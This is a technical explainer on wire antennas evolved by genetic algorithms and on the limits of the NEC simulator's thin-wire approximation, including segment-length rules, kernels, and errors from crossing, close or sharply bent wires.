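# Evolved wire antennas that exploit the thin-wire approximation in electromagnetic simulation codes

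## What is a genetic wire antenna, and how is one designed?

A genetic wire antenna is a radio antenna made of metal wire whose shape comes from a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of designs, then recombines and mutates the better ones over many generations. Engineers have designed antennas this way since the 1990s. Instead of building each candidate, they simulate how it would radiate, usually with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC) from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the algorithm ranks the candidates by the results. NEC assumes that a wire is so thin that only the current along its length matters. This thin-wire approximation is accurate only for some arrangements of wire. A genetic algorithm that can place wires anywhere will sometimes produce other arrangements, for which NEC may calculate a performance that no real antenna would have.

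Linden (1997), in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reserved the name "genetic antenna" for designs that come straight from the algorithm and follow no existing type. In a looser use of the method, an engineer fixes the general form and leaves only the dimensions to the algorithm. The usual example is the Yagi, the row of parallel rods familiar from rooftop television reception. Its rods stay parallel and never cross, whatever their lengths and spacings, while the wires in a free-form design may cross.

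### Antenna terms

An antenna turns a signal on a cable into a radio wave, and does the reverse when it receives. Linden defines a wire as a conductor much longer than it is thick, and a wire antenna as one made mainly of wires, which need not touch. An antenna's behaviour depends on its size relative to the wavelength, the distance a wave covers in one cycle (about 19 centimetres at 1,600 MHz). A scaled-down copy of an antenna therefore behaves like the original if the frequency is raised in proportion. Linden tested a one-sixth scale model of a feed antenna for the Arecibo radio telescope at about 1,410 MHz, six times the frequency of around 235 MHz for which the full-size antenna was designed.

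The radiation pattern shows how strongly an antenna radiates in each direction. Gain puts a number on one direction by comparing the antenna with an ideal one that spreads the same input power evenly over a sphere. If S is the power density at distance r and P_in is the power fed in, then

gain = 4πr²S / P_in

Directivity is the same ratio with the radiated power, P_rad, in place of P_in, so it describes only the shape of the pattern. Gain equals directivity multiplied by P_rad/P_in. An antenna without an amplifier cannot radiate more power than it takes in, so its gain cannot exceed its directivity. The two are equal only when no power is lost as heat.

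Engineers usually state gain in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. A loss of 3 dB halves the power, and a loss of 20 dB divides it by 100. The unit dBi means that the gain is relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

Input impedance is the ratio of voltage to current at the point where the cable meets the antenna. If it differs from the cable's impedance, commonly 50 ohms, part of the signal reflects back. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) measures this mismatch as the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and no real passive antenna can go below it. Linden considered 3 or less adequate for many low-power uses.

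A ground plane is a metal sheet under the antenna, such as a car roof, that acts as an electrical mirror. Polarization is the direction of the wave's electric field. In circular polarization, the field rotates as the wave travels. This suits satellite links because the ionosphere can rotate a fixed polarization out of alignment with the receiving antenna.

### What NEC calculates

NEC uses the moment method. It divides every wire into short straight segments, typically between a hundredth and a tenth of a wavelength long, and solves a system of linear equations that relates the unknown current on each segment to the currents on all the others. It then calculates the radiation pattern and input impedance from these currents.

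The program reads a plain text file in which each line is an instruction, still called a "card" after the punched cards of the program's early years. A GW card creates a wire and specifies its number, how many segments it is divided into, and the coordinates of its two ends and its radius in metres. In a sample file that Linden printed, the second wire is about 60 millimetres long, with a radius of one millimetre and five segments. Each segment is therefore about 12 millimetres long, or roughly 0.064 wavelengths at the file's frequency of 1,600 MHz. Other cards specify the ground plane, the signal source, the frequency and the angles at which the program should report the gain. The format allows a user to enter two wires that pass through each other.

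*The Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)*, by Burke, Miller and Poggio (2004), who wrote the program, traces it to BRACT, a code from about 1967 that the California firm MBAssociates used to predict radar echoes from chaff. In 1971 the US armed services hired the firm to turn a descendant of BRACT into a documented antenna program. The first version called NEC followed in 1977, and NEC-2 in 1980. NEC-3 (1983) added buried wires, and NEC-4 (1990) improved the treatment of very low frequencies and of wires whose radius changes in steps. The US government regarded NEC-3 as militarily critical and restricted its distribution. NEC-2 had no such controls and spread over the internet with its source code, which helps explain why most work on evolved antennas used it.

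According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020), a newer version, NEC-5, solves the equations with a method that overcomes many limitations of the "point-matched" algorithm in the earlier codes, which enforced the equations only at chosen points on the wires. The laboratory still licenses NEC-5 but no longer maintains it, according to its product page, *NEC, v5.0*.

### The design loop

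Linden explained the genetic algorithm with an example small enough to follow by hand. A wire half a wavelength long, fed at its centre, has a second, unfed wire behind it as a reflector. The engineer wants the most gain straight ahead and can vary the reflector's length and its distance from the fed wire.

The first step is the encoding, the rule that turns a string or tree of numbers into an antenna's geometry. In Linden's program, seven binary digits stand for the length and seven for the distance, in steps of about 0.015 wavelengths, so 14 digits describe a complete antenna. The program generated twenty such strings at random. For each one it calculated the dimensions, wrote an input file, ran NEC-2 and read the forward gain from the output, then used this gain as the score. The best of the twenty scored 5.40 dB, and the top ten averaged 4.43 dB.

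Selection came next. The program kept the top ten and discarded the rest. It then drew parents from the survivors by a weighted lottery, in which a better score buys a larger share of the tickets, and made ten children to refill the population. Each child took the front of its string from one parent and the remainder from the other, an operation called crossover. Mutation then flipped a few digits at random. One child in the second generation arose as follows:

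| String | Digits | Gain (dB, high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 01101110001 001 | 5.39 |
| Second parent | 00000000010 000 | 3.85 |
| Child after crossover | 01101110001 000 | not simulated |
| Child after mutation of digit 7 | 01101100001 000 | 5.47 |

The child outperformed every antenna of the first generation, though one of its parents was mediocre. The average of the top ten rose to 5.00 dB in the second generation. The run later found the best antenna in the search space, which had a gain of 6.9 dBi. Its reflector was 0.48 wavelengths long and 0.14 wavelengths behind the fed wire. Linden conceded that such a small population does not usually find the best antenna.

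Full-size problems use the same loop with more numbers. For these, Linden came to prefer strings of real numbers to strings of binary digits. Crossover then works on one number at a time. The program takes three parents, fits a parabola to their scores as a function of that number, and gives the child the value at the parabola's best point. A typical run had 175 antennas, kept the top 30 per cent from each generation and mutated about 0.6 per cent of the numbers. Linden also tried a tree encoding, in which nodes are points in space and branches are wires, so that an antenna could fork and grow.

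The score usually has to combine several goals, such as high gain, low VSWR and little radiation to the sides. Linden mostly used a weighted sum of the separate measures, with lower scores being better. A run stops when the scores no longer improve, the surviving designs have become nearly identical, or the run reaches its limit on simulations.

### Why a fast, approximate simulator

Most randomly chosen wire shapes make poor antennas. Linden tested random designs on his hardest problem, the crooked-wire genetic antenna, in which several straight wires join end to end and the algorithm chooses the bends. He scored each design by how unevenly it covered the sky, so lower was better, and counted about 800 or less as acceptable. More than 360,000 random designs averaged about 22,000, and only 53 scored below 4,000. The genetic algorithm needed about 9,000 NEC-2 runs for each acceptable antenna.

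Linden estimated that pure random search would take 6.3 × 10¹⁴ runs. He got that figure by extending a bell curve far beyond the designs he had sampled, so its exact size is unreliable. A fairer comparison is with a search that picks the best random designs and improves them in small steps. He estimated that this would have needed over 27,000 runs, about three times as many as the genetic algorithm.

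Nine thousand runs are practical only if each one is short. On a personal computer of the day, NEC-2 simulated an antenna of under 100 segments in less than 20 seconds, and an antenna over an infinite ground plane in a few seconds. Accurately modelling the 1.2-metre-square ground plane used in the measurements took more than 24 hours per run. At that rate, the search for one good antenna would have taken one computer about 25 years, so Linden optimized over the infinite plane and accepted some disagreement with measurement.

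He also argued that the loss of accuracy does little harm, because a genetic algorithm only needs a simulator that ranks designs correctly, even if its absolute results are wrong. If one run takes longer than a minute, he suggests, among other things, looking for a faster simulator even if it is less accurate. To save time, he used so few segments that his own models came close to violating NEC-2's assumptions, though by his account they did not violate them, and he lost a few per cent of accuracy. When he checked the winning designs more carefully after a run, he rarely found them significantly worse.

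The argument is sound as long as the errors are small or affect all designs equally. An error that overstates the performance of one kind of geometry changes the ranking, and the algorithm will then produce more designs of that kind.

### Origins at Rome Laboratory

The work began at Rome Laboratory, a US Air Force research laboratory. In his acknowledgments, Linden credits Randy Haupt with introducing him to genetic algorithms. Haupt, an Air Force officer, had used them to decide which elements to leave out of large antenna arrays. Edward Altshuler, an experienced antenna designer, taught Linden about wire antennas and NEC-2, and built and measured many of the resulting antennas. Linden and Altshuler published an overview in the *Microwave Journal* in March 1996, a conference paper on Yagis that July, and a journal article in January 1997 on a monopole (a single upright wire over a ground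 plane) with a folded section added. Linden submitted his thesis in August 1997.

Some earlier work had already optimized wire shapes automatically. In their 1985 book on curved wire antennas, Friedrich Landstorfer and Reinhard Sacher started from a straight wire, bent it only within a plane and improved it by conventional step-by-step search. Altshuler and Linden (1998), in *Process for the design of antennas using genetic algorithms*, a patent assigned to the Air Force, claimed a broader process. An engineer normally picks a structure and calculates its properties, but in their process the engineer specifies the properties and the computer finds a structure, with the overall size as the main constraint and the shape left open. The patent reports that they built and measured two crooked-wire antennas. The general approach is still used with other simulators. Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues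 (2024), in *Design of Antennas from Primitive Shapes Using Genetic Algorithms*, evolved antennas from simple solid shapes and evaluated them with XFdtd, a commercial program.

### When the score and the antenna part ways

A genetic algorithm optimises only the score. Linden saw this in his high-gain Yagis, which did well on the qualities he had scored and less well on some he had left out. Researchers in artificial intelligence call the general problem specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as meeting an objective exactly as written while missing the result its designer wanted. A discussion published with *Specification gaming* distinguishes two causes, an incomplete score and mistaken assumptions about the environment, and both can affect evolved antennas. An engineer can include every desired quality in the score and still get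 a useless design, because the score is calculated from NEC simulations rather than measurements of a real antenna.

The inventors, Altshuler and Linden, knew of the danger early. They instruct users of their process to choose an encoding that will not produce errors that crash the simulation or that the score fails to take into account. Linden was more explicit in his thesis, warning that with a poor encoding the algorithm can easily break the rules on which the simulator depends and find designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible".

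## How does the code model a wire, and why do short or thick segments mislead it?

The rules Linden warned about follow from how NEC calculates the current on a wire, and several apply even to a single straight wire. NEC replaces the wire with a thread of current and enforces the laws of electromagnetism at only one point on each segment. Both simplifications can fail if the segments are the wrong length.

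### The equation for the current

Charge moves freely in a perfect conductor, so the total electric field along its surface must be zero. Two fields add up there: the one that the source applies, and the one that the wire's own current and charge produce. The unknown current is therefore the one whose field cancels the applied field everywhere on the wire. Burke and Poggio (1981), in *Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)*, the manual for NEC-2, turn this condition into an integral equation, in which the unknown stands inside an integral. For a straight wire along the z axis it reduces to

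E(z) = (jη/k) (d²/dz² + k²) ∫ K(z − z′) I(z′) dz′

E(z) is the applied field at position z along the wire, I(z′) is the current at position z′, and the integral runs over the whole wire. The wave number k is 2π/λ, where λ is the wavelength. η is the impedance of free space, about 377 ohms, and j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of phase. The k² term gives the field of the current itself, and the second derivative gives the field of the charge that collects wherever the current changes along the wire. The kernel K describes how strongly, and with what phase, the current at one point affects the field at another.

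Burke and Poggio divide the thin-wire approximation, which keeps this equation simple, into four assumptions. They neglect any current that flows around the wire rather than along it, and any variation of the lengthwise current around the circumference. They replace the surface current with a filament, an infinitely thin thread of current on the wire's axis. Finally, they enforce the zero-field condition only in the lengthwise direction. They consider these assumptions valid as long as the wire's radius is much smaller than both its length and the wavelength.

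### Exact and reduced kernels

The choice of kernel depends on where the current flows. If it stays on the surface and spreads evenly around the wire, the result is the exact kernel, which averages the effect of a thin ring of current. If a filament on the axis replaces it, the result is the reduced kernel. Mavrogordatos, Mystilidis and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating Oscillatory Approximate-Kernel Solutions for Cylindrical Antennas Embedded in a Conducting Medium*, set out both. For a wire in air, and in NEC's sign convention, they are

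K_exact(z) = (1/8π²) ∫ e^(−jkR)/R dφ, with R = √(z² + 4a² sin²(φ/2))

K_reduced(z) = e^(−jkR₀)/(4πR₀), with R₀ = √(z² + a²)

Here a is the wire's radius, z is the distance along the wire between the two points, and the angle φ runs once around the wire, from −π to π. The reduced kernel avoids an integral at every evaluation, and engineers still use it. *Lunar regolith effects on low-frequency antennas for Dark Ages 21-cm measurements* (2026), a study of antennas for radio astronomy on the Moon, uses it to calculate wire currents.

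The two kernels agree at a distance. The reduced kernel is about 0.5 per cent too high ten radii along the wire, and about 10 per cent too high at one radius. As the distance approaches zero, the exact kernel rises without limit because a point on the surface lies within the current, while the reduced kernel levels off at 1/(4πa) because the surface is never nearer than one radius to the axis.

### From the equation to a matrix

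A computer cannot solve for the current at infinitely many points. The moment method therefore assumes a current with a finite number of unknowns and enforces the equation at an equal number of points. On segment number j, NEC assumes

I_j(s) = A_j + B_j sin k(s − s_j) + C_j cos k(s − s_j)

where s is the distance along the wire, s_j is the position of the segment's centre, and A_j, B_j and C_j are constants. The current on a thin wire is close to sinusoidal, so this form needs few segments, and the fields of the sine and cosine parts have closed formulas.

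Conditions at the ends of the segment remove two of the three constants, leaving one unknown amplitude per segment. Where two segments of equal radius meet, the current and the charge per unit length must be continuous. At a free end, the current must fall almost to zero. Each amplitude scales a basis function, a fixed current shape that peaks on its own segment, extends over the adjoining ones and fades to zero at their far ends. The total current is the sum of these scaled shapes.

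NEC then enforces the zero-field condition at the match point in the centre of each segment. For N segments, this gives N equations:

G_i1 α₁ + G_i2 α₂ + … + G_iN α_N = E_i, for i = 1 to N

The unknown α_j is the amplitude of basis function j. G_ij is the negative of the field that one unit of this function produces at match point i, and E_i is the applied field there. If a voltage V is applied across one segment of length Δ, E_i is V/Δ on that segment and zero on the others. NEC solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, which takes about N³/3 multiplications for N segments, so doubling the number of segments makes this step take about eight times as long. The input impedance is V divided by the current at the centre of the fed segment.

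The code does not force the field to zero between the match points. In the *NEC-5 Validation Manual*, Burke (2019) plotted the field that NEC-4 calculates along a half-wave dipole, a straight wire half a wavelength long with a source at its centre. The modelled wire had nine segments and a radius of 0.001 wavelengths. Away from the fed segment, the field was nearly a hundred times weaker than on it, with sharp dips near the match points.

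The source model also requires the fed segment and its neighbours to be the same length. The model sets the field to V/Δ at one point, which produces the intended voltage only if the field drops sharply at both ends of the fed segment, and it does so only when the lengths match. When Burke made the fed segment of a dipole ten times shorter than its neighbours, the field spread well beyond that segment, and both the total voltage and the input admittance (the ratio of current to voltage at the source) were wrong.

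### Limits set by the wavelength

*Structure Modeling Guidelines*, a chapter of the NEC-2 user's guide, recommends segments shorter than about 0.1 wavelengths. It allows somewhat longer ones on long wires without abrupt changes, and advises 0.05 wavelengths or less in critical regions. Segments need to be short because NEC finds only one amplitude for each, so it cannot represent a current that varies within a segment in a more complicated way than the three-term formula allows. Linden, who listed NEC-2's limits in an appendix to his thesis, accepted up to 0.2 wavelengths where the current is weak and varies smoothly.

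Very short segments cause a different problem, because the constant and cosine terms become nearly identical. The guide advises against segments shorter than about 0.001 wavelengths for this reason. The cosine falls 5 per cent between the centre and the end of a segment 0.1 wavelengths long, but only five parts in a million if the segment is 0.001 wavelengths long. The program relies on this difference to distinguish the two terms, and a computer that works to seven significant digits retains only about two digits of it. With more precise arithmetic, segments can be shorter before the same problem appears.

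Linden also lists circulating currents as a risk when segments are shorter than 1/250 of a wavelength. The likely cause is a weakness that Burke describes in NEC-4. The field from the charges on a nearby antenna should add up to zero around a closed loop of wire. NEC-4 samples the field only at the match points, so the sum is slightly wrong, and the error acts as a false voltage that drives a current around the loop. A wire with a free end has no closed path for this current. As the frequency falls, the false current grows, although the real one should shrink.

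The guide also requires the wire's radius a to be small relative to the wavelength λ, with 2πa/λ much less than 1. On a thick wire, the current may differ from one side to the other, and neither of NEC-2's kernels allows for this. Burke and Poggio put the practical limit on 2πa/λ at about 0.08 for the reduced kernel. At 1,600 MHz, the frequency of Linden's crooked-wire antennas, that is a radius of about 2.3 millimetres.

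### Why finer division can make the answer worse

An engineer who doubts a simulation normally divides the model into shorter segments and checks whether the result stops changing. The guide suggests using more segments when the result depends strongly on their number. With the reduced kernel, this stops working once the segments are much shorter than the wire's radius, because the calculated current then swings between large positive and negative values near the source and the free ends of the wire.

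George Fikioris and T. T. Wu explained this in 2001. Mystilidis, Papakanellos and colleagues (2020), in *On the Application of Numerical Methods to Hallén's Equation*, restate their result and extend it to antennas in conducting surroundings such as soil. The cause is that the equation with the reduced kernel has no solution. An infinitely long wire with a voltage V across a tiny gap at z = 0 is the easiest case. Integrating the equation for the current gives

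∫ K(z − z′) I(z′) dz′ = (V/2η) e^(−jk|z|)

The right-hand side has a corner at z = 0, where its slope jumps. The reduced kernel is smooth, so the integral on the left is smooth for any ordinary current and cannot equal the right-hand side. The exact kernel becomes infinite at zero distance, which allows the integral to have a corner, and the equation with this kernel has a solution.

A moment-method program still produces an answer, because it enforces the equation only approximately, with a finite number of unknowns. To imitate the corner, it has to use the finest pattern that the segments allow, a current that reverses direction from each segment to the next. The field of such a pattern on the axis dies away quickly with distance. At the wire's surface, it is weaker by a factor of about e^(−πa/Δ), so the program has to make the current larger by about the same factor to have any effect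 there. Mystilidis and colleagues give the approximate size of the false current on segment n, counted from the source, for segments much shorter than the radius:

|I_n| ≈ (π³/32√2) (kΔV/η) √(Δ/a) e^(πa/Δ) / cosh(πnΔ/2a)

This is the leading term, which a further factor corrects slightly. The exponential dominates, and halving the segment length squares it. The exponential equals 23 when the segment length equals the radius, 535 at half the radius and about 290,000 at a quarter.

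Mystilidis and colleagues checked the formula on a half-wave dipole at 500 MHz with a radius of 4.2 millimetres and 401 segments, each about 0.75 millimetres long. The imaginary part of the calculated current was −266 amperes per volt at the source, +257 on the next segment and −233 on the one after. The formula, with its correction, predicts 249 at the source. A real half-wave dipole in air draws roughly a hundredth of an ampere per volt. Their simulated dipole was in damp soil, but the soil had almost no effect on the imaginary part of the current.

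More precise arithmetic removes the rounding errors that occur when segments are too short for the wavelength, but it does not remove these oscillations, because they are not rounding errors. They are also not limited to one program. Mystilidis and colleagues assumed a constant current on each segment, which NEC does not, but they report that other basis functions also produce oscillations. The formula may differ.

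Outside the wire, the fields of the false currents largely cancel, and the total field resembles that of the correct current. A program can therefore compute a plausible radiation pattern from an absurd current. The cancellation does not correct the input impedance, which depends directly on the current at the source. To remedy this, Mavrogordatos and colleagues use the cancellation to recover a smooth "effective current" from the magnetic field that the oscillating current produces at the wire's surface. *An Effective-Current Approach for Hallén's Equation in Center-Fed Dipole Antennas* (2019) applies the same method to imperfectly conducting wires.

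### The extended kernel

NEC-2 offers a partial remedy within the calculation itself. An EK card in the input file switches on the extended kernel, which treats the current as a tube on the wire's surface. Burke and Poggio expand the field of this tube in powers of the radius. The first term is the reduced kernel, and they keep one more, proportional to a². Higher terms would have taken too much computing time. On the wire's own surface, the extended kernel is

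K_extended = K_reduced × [1 − (a²/2R₀²)(1 + jkR₀) + (a⁴/4R₀⁴)(3 + 3jkR₀ − k²R₀²)]

At a distance of one radius along the wire, this correction cuts the error from about 10 to about 3 per cent. But the kernel remains finite at zero distance, so the equation still has no solution. Mystilidis and colleagues found that the extended kernel makes the oscillations milder and slower but does not eliminate them.

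The user's guide expresses the limits for both kernels as the ratio of segment length to radius, Δ/a:

| Kernel | Field error below 1% | Reasonable current |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced (the default) | Δ/a above about 8 | Δ/a down to about 2 |
| Extended | Δ/a down to about 2 | Δ/a down to about 0.5 |

The 1 per cent is the error in the field that a segment's current produces on the segment itself, which is one element of the matrix. According to the guide, the error in the final current tends to be smaller.

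Linden's list, which cites the NEC-2 documentation, gives a ratio above 2 for 1 per cent accuracy and above 0.5 for reasonable results. These limits apply to the extended kernel, but the list leaves out that condition. Without that kernel, which the EK card turns on, the limits are 8 and 2.

The EK card would not fully justify the looser limits for a crooked wire either. Even with the extended kernel switched on, NEC-2 uses the reduced kernel at bends, so the stricter limits still apply next to each one. A tube of current, unlike a filament, cannot stay continuous around its whole circumference at a corner, and Burke and Poggio found that this mismatch reduced accuracy.

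Cebik, in *Appreciating EK*, a tutorial by a radio amateur, measured the effect of the card on a straight dipole at 300 MHz. The wire was 0.4836 metres long and always had nine segments of about 54 millimetres. Only the radius changed, from 0.1 to 53.7 millimetres. Some of the calculated input impedances, in ohms, were:

| Δ/a | NEC-2, reduced | NEC-2, extended | NEC-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 | 72.1 − j0.0 | 72.1 − j0.0 | 72.1 − j0.0 |
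| 5.37 | 92.0 + j33.3 | 90.7 + j31.7 | 91.5 + j32.4 |
| 4 | 97.3 + j32.1 | 94.6 + j30.0 | 95.7 + j30.1 |
| 2 | 114.3 + j9.2 | 102.4 + j12.2 | 102.4 + j5.1 |
| 1 | 54.1 − j58.4 | 86.3 − j31.8 | 51.9 − j46.3 |

From a ratio of 4 down to 2, the extended kernel was clearly closer to NEC-4. The gain hardly changed down to a ratio of 2, where all three calculations gave 2.26 or 2.27 dBi. At a ratio of 1, the three results disagreed so much that Cebik declined to pick the most reliable. At that thickness, 2πa/λ is about 0.34, which also strains the limit on radius.

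Cebik repeated the exercise with a square loop, which has four bends, and the extended kernel did not help. At a ratio of 2, it moved the source resistance further from NEC-4's 81 ohms, from 87 ohms with the reduced kernel to 93.

### What changed in NEC-4 and NEC-5

NEC-4 places the current filament on the wire's surface and enforces the zero-field condition on the axis, reversing NEC-2's arrangement. This corrected a fault in NEC-2, which converged to the wrong current where the radius changes in a step. The filament and match point are still at least one radius apart, so the kernel is still a reduced one. NEC-4 also closes the ends of wires with flat caps, which matter when the ratio of segment length to radius is about 2 or less. The NEC-4 manual, as quoted by Cebik, describes this treatment as about as effective as the extended kernel, and NEC-4 no longer has the EK option. The limits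 on segment length relative to radius therefore changed little. Burke later wrote that accuracy with a reduced kernel declines when this ratio falls below about 5, and that the current "blows up" when the segments are much shorter than the radius.

NEC-5 removed the lower limit on the ratio of segment length to radius by approximating the exact kernel. It splits e^(−jkR)/R into 1/R, which becomes infinite at R = 0, and a smooth remainder. It integrates 1/R accurately around the wire and uses the reduced kernel only for the remainder. Burke also calls this an extended kernel, but unlike the one in NEC-2, it becomes infinite at zero distance, as the exact kernel does.

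NEC-5 also assumes that the current varies linearly along each segment. With no cosine term, it avoids the problem of distinguishing a cosine from a constant, but it may need somewhat more segments than earlier versions to reach the same accuracy. Like them, it ignores how the current varies around the wire, so very thick wires remain a problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) still supplies NEC-4.2, which uses the older method, on request.

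### A half-wave dipole at 300 MHz

At 300 MHz, the wavelength is almost exactly one metre, so a half-wave dipole is 500 millimetres long. Divided into N equal segments, it has a segment length of 500/N millimetres. The number of segments that each limit allows depends strongly on the radius:

| Limit | Radius 10 mm | Radius 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| No segment longer than 0.1 wavelengths | at least 5 | at least 5 |
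| Reduced kernel, field error below 1% | at most 6 | at most 62 |
| Reduced kernel, reasonable current | at most 25 | at most 250 |
| Extended kernel, field error below 1% | at most 25 | at most 250 |
| Extended kernel, reasonable current | at most 100 | at most 1,000 |
| No segment shorter than 0.001 wavelengths | at most 500 | at most 500 |

With the reduced kernel, the thick rod can only have five segments if the dipole has a single source at its centre. NEC-2 places the source on a segment, so the number of segments must be odd, and five is the only odd number that meets both the limit on length and the 1 per cent limit. The guide's advice to use segments of 0.05 wavelengths or less in critical regions would require at least ten, which breaks the 1 per cent limit. The thin wire can have any odd number of segments from 5 to 61.

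Burke modelled a dipole with the proportions of the thick rod, using progressively shorter segments. With the reduced kernel, the current was already unstable near the source and the ends at 80 segments, where the ratio of segment length to radius is about 0.6. The input admittance rose to absurd values when the ratio fell below about 0.16, beyond roughly 310 segments. With the new kernel in NEC-5, the admittance varied smoothly up to 5,000 segments, a ratio of 0.01.

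A genetic algorithm changes the lengths of the wires from one candidate to the next, so if each wire has a fixed number of segments, shorter wires have shorter segments. A wire with a radius of 1 millimetre and five segments violates the reduced kernel's 1 per cent limit when it is shorter than 40 millimetres, and the looser limit when it is shorter than 10 millimetres. Using fewer segments on short wires helps, but a wire of this radius shorter than 8 millimetres violates the 1 per cent limit even as a single segment.

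## What goes wrong when wires run close, cross or join badly?

A model can respect every limit on segment length and radius and still give wrong results, because those limits apply to each wire separately. NEC has further rules for wires that meet, cross or run side by side. Breaking them can cause errors, some of which engineers have measured on real antennas. For others there is only a warning in the documentation.

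### How NEC decides what is connected

An input file contains no instruction for joining two wires, so NEC compares the coordinates of segment ends. According to *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, it treats two ends as connected if the gap between them is less than about a thousandth of the shortest segment's length. For the 12-millimetre segments in Linden's sample file, this tolerance is about 0.012 millimetres. Two ends a tenth of a millimetre apart are therefore separate in the model, although a drop of solder would close that gap in a real antenna.

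NEC applies two conditions at each junction. The currents flowing into it must add up to zero, and the charge near it must divide among the wires according to their radii. T. T. Wu and R. W. P. King derived the second condition:

dI/ds = Q / [ln(2/ka) − 0.5772]

Here dI/ds, the rate at which the current changes along a wire at the junction, is proportional to the charge per unit length. The wire's radius is a, k is the wave number, and Q is the same for every wire at the junction. The formula does not include the angle between the wires.

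NEC compares the ends of segments, not of whole wires, so a junction can also form partway along two wires. If two equal wires cross at their midpoints, whether NEC connects them depends on the number of segments, even though the physical antenna is the same. With four segments each, both wires have a segment boundary at the crossing, and NEC connects them, but with five, the crossing falls in the middle of a segment on both wires, and NEC leaves them unconnected.

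### Crossing wires

If two segments cross anywhere except at their ends, NEC models no current flowing between them. Real bare wires would touch at the crossing and share current, so nobody can build the crossing as modelled. Real wires that cross twice would also form a closed loop that is missing from the model.

A second error, which Linden warned can be large, arises if the match point of one segment lies inside the other wire. It comes from how NEC-2 calculates the field of one wire at a match point on another. If the match point is a distance ρ from the first wire's axis, NEC-2 uses the distance √(ρ² + a²), where a is the radius of the wire the match point belongs to. This distance is never zero, so the calculation runs normally even when the two wires overlap.

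NEC-2 also multiplies the part of the field that points away from the first wire by ρ/√(ρ² + a²). Close to a long charged wire, this part of the field is inversely proportional to distance, so the calculated value is proportional to

ρ / (ρ² + a²)

The calculated field is zero when the match point lies on the other wire's axis and greatest when it is one radius away. For wires of 1 millimetre radius, moving the crossing by 1 millimetre can therefore change the field from zero to its maximum. The field also points in opposite directions on the two sides of the crossing, so its effects along a real segment would partly cancel, but NEC samples it at one point and applies that value to the whole segment.

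A match point can easily fall inside another wire when two wires cross. If two wires with 12-millimetre segments and a radius of 1 millimetre cross at right angles at a random point, each wire has about a one in six chance of having a match point inside the other. The chance that at least one does is about 30 per cent.

In *Within the Lines*, Cebik recommends keeping crossing wires several diameters apart, though he knows of no firm limit. A familiar case is the boom of a Yagi, the metal tube that supports the rods and crosses them at right angles. A real boom that touches or nearly touches the rods changes the length they need for the antenna to work properly. In *When Not to Use NEC for Antenna Modeling*, Cebik points out that the boom has no effect on the rods in NEC-2 and NEC-4. This is probably because the real current spreads around and across the boom, while NEC allows current only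 along it. Many Yagi designers compensate by giving each rod in the model a short, thick section at its centre.

NEC-4 therefore does not solve the problem. The validation tests that Burke lists for NEC-5 cover close parallel wires, small loops and junctions between wires and surfaces, but not crossing wires.

### Close parallel wires

When two parallel wires carry opposite currents, the charges on them attract each other, and the current crowds onto the facing sides of the wires. The thin-wire approximation misses this effect because it assumes that current flows evenly around each wire's circumference.

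Burke tested how close two wires can be before it matters. He modelled a pair of wires 10 metres long and 1 millimetre in radius, with opposite voltages at their centres, at about 300 MHz. From the way the input admittance changed with frequency, he calculated the characteristic impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave travelling along the pair. The exact value for an ideal pair is

Z₀ = (η/π) cosh⁻¹(s/d)

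where s is the distance between the wires' centres, d is their diameter and η is about 377 ohms. If the current stayed evenly spread, the impedance would instead be (η/π) ln(2s/d). The two formulas give:

| Spacing ÷ diameter | Exact impedance (ohms) | Evenly spread current (ohms) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 359 | 359 | under 1% |
| 2 | 158 | 166 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 115 | 132 | 14% |
| 1.1 | 53 | 95 | 78% |

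Burke's simulations agree with this pattern, as none of the thin-wire models followed the exact curve when the spacing was less than about two diameters. NEC-5 was no better than NEC-4, because its improved kernel still assumes that the current is even around the wire. NEC-5 can avoid the error only if the user models each wire as a tube of small flat patches. Burke used 400 patches along each wire and eight around it, and this model followed the exact curve down to a spacing of 1.1 diameters. Using 3,200 patches per wire would probably take too much computation for a genetic algorithm that needs thousands of simulations.

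Unequal segments on neighbouring wires add a separate error. According to Linden's summary, *NEC and ESP codes* (Peng, Balanis and Barber, 1993), which compiles modelling rules for NEC and another moment-method program, advises dividing close parallel wires into identical segments. Cebik gives the same advice and attributes it to the NEC-2 documentation. The likely reason is that each match point is then opposite the centre of a segment on the other wire. If the segments are misaligned, a match point may be opposite a boundary between segments, where the field of the assumed current is less accurate.

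Peng and colleagues also advise using radii close to those of the real wires. Otherwise, an engineer could make any pair of wires satisfy the spacing limit by entering a smaller radius, but the model would then describe a different antenna.

### Wires that meet at a sharp angle

Two wires that join correctly at their ends can still overlap near the joint if the angle between them is small. NEC accepts any angle, but *Structure Modeling Guidelines* calls the result "meaningless" when the match point of one segment falls inside the other.

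The smallest angle that avoids this follows from simple geometry. If both segments have length Δ and radius a, each match point is Δ/2 from the joint, and its distance from the other wire's axis is (Δ/2) sin θ. That distance must be greater than a, so

sin θ > 2a/Δ

| Segment length ÷ radius | Smallest angle |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7° |
| 12 | 9.6° |
| 8 | 14.5° |
| 4 | 30° |
| 2 | 90° |

Shorter segments make the problem worse because their match points, which are at the segment centres, are closer to the joint. NEC-2 tolerates segments only twice as long as the wire's radius on a straight wire, but with segments that short, even a right-angled bend puts each match point on the surface of the other wire. The guide warns of "severe error" if the centre of a segment falls within the other's radius at a bend.

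These angles exclude only the worst cases. The guide says that even without an overlap, the calculated current may be unreliable near the joint but accurate further away. Current crowding also persists at larger angles. For segments 12 times as long as the radius, the match points are at least two diameters apart only when the angle is 39 degrees or more.

NEC-4 still has this problem, and NEC-5 fixes part of it. Burke modelled a square loop with sides of 0.1 wavelengths and a wire radius of 0.01 wavelengths, dividing it into shorter and shorter segments. NEC-4 failed once the segments were shorter than about one wire radius. NEC-5 converged smoothly, even with many segments buried inside others at the corners. This convergence shows that the calculation is stable but doesn't prove it correct, because NEC-5 still ignores how the current varies around the wire at a bend. The test also covered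 only right-angle bends.

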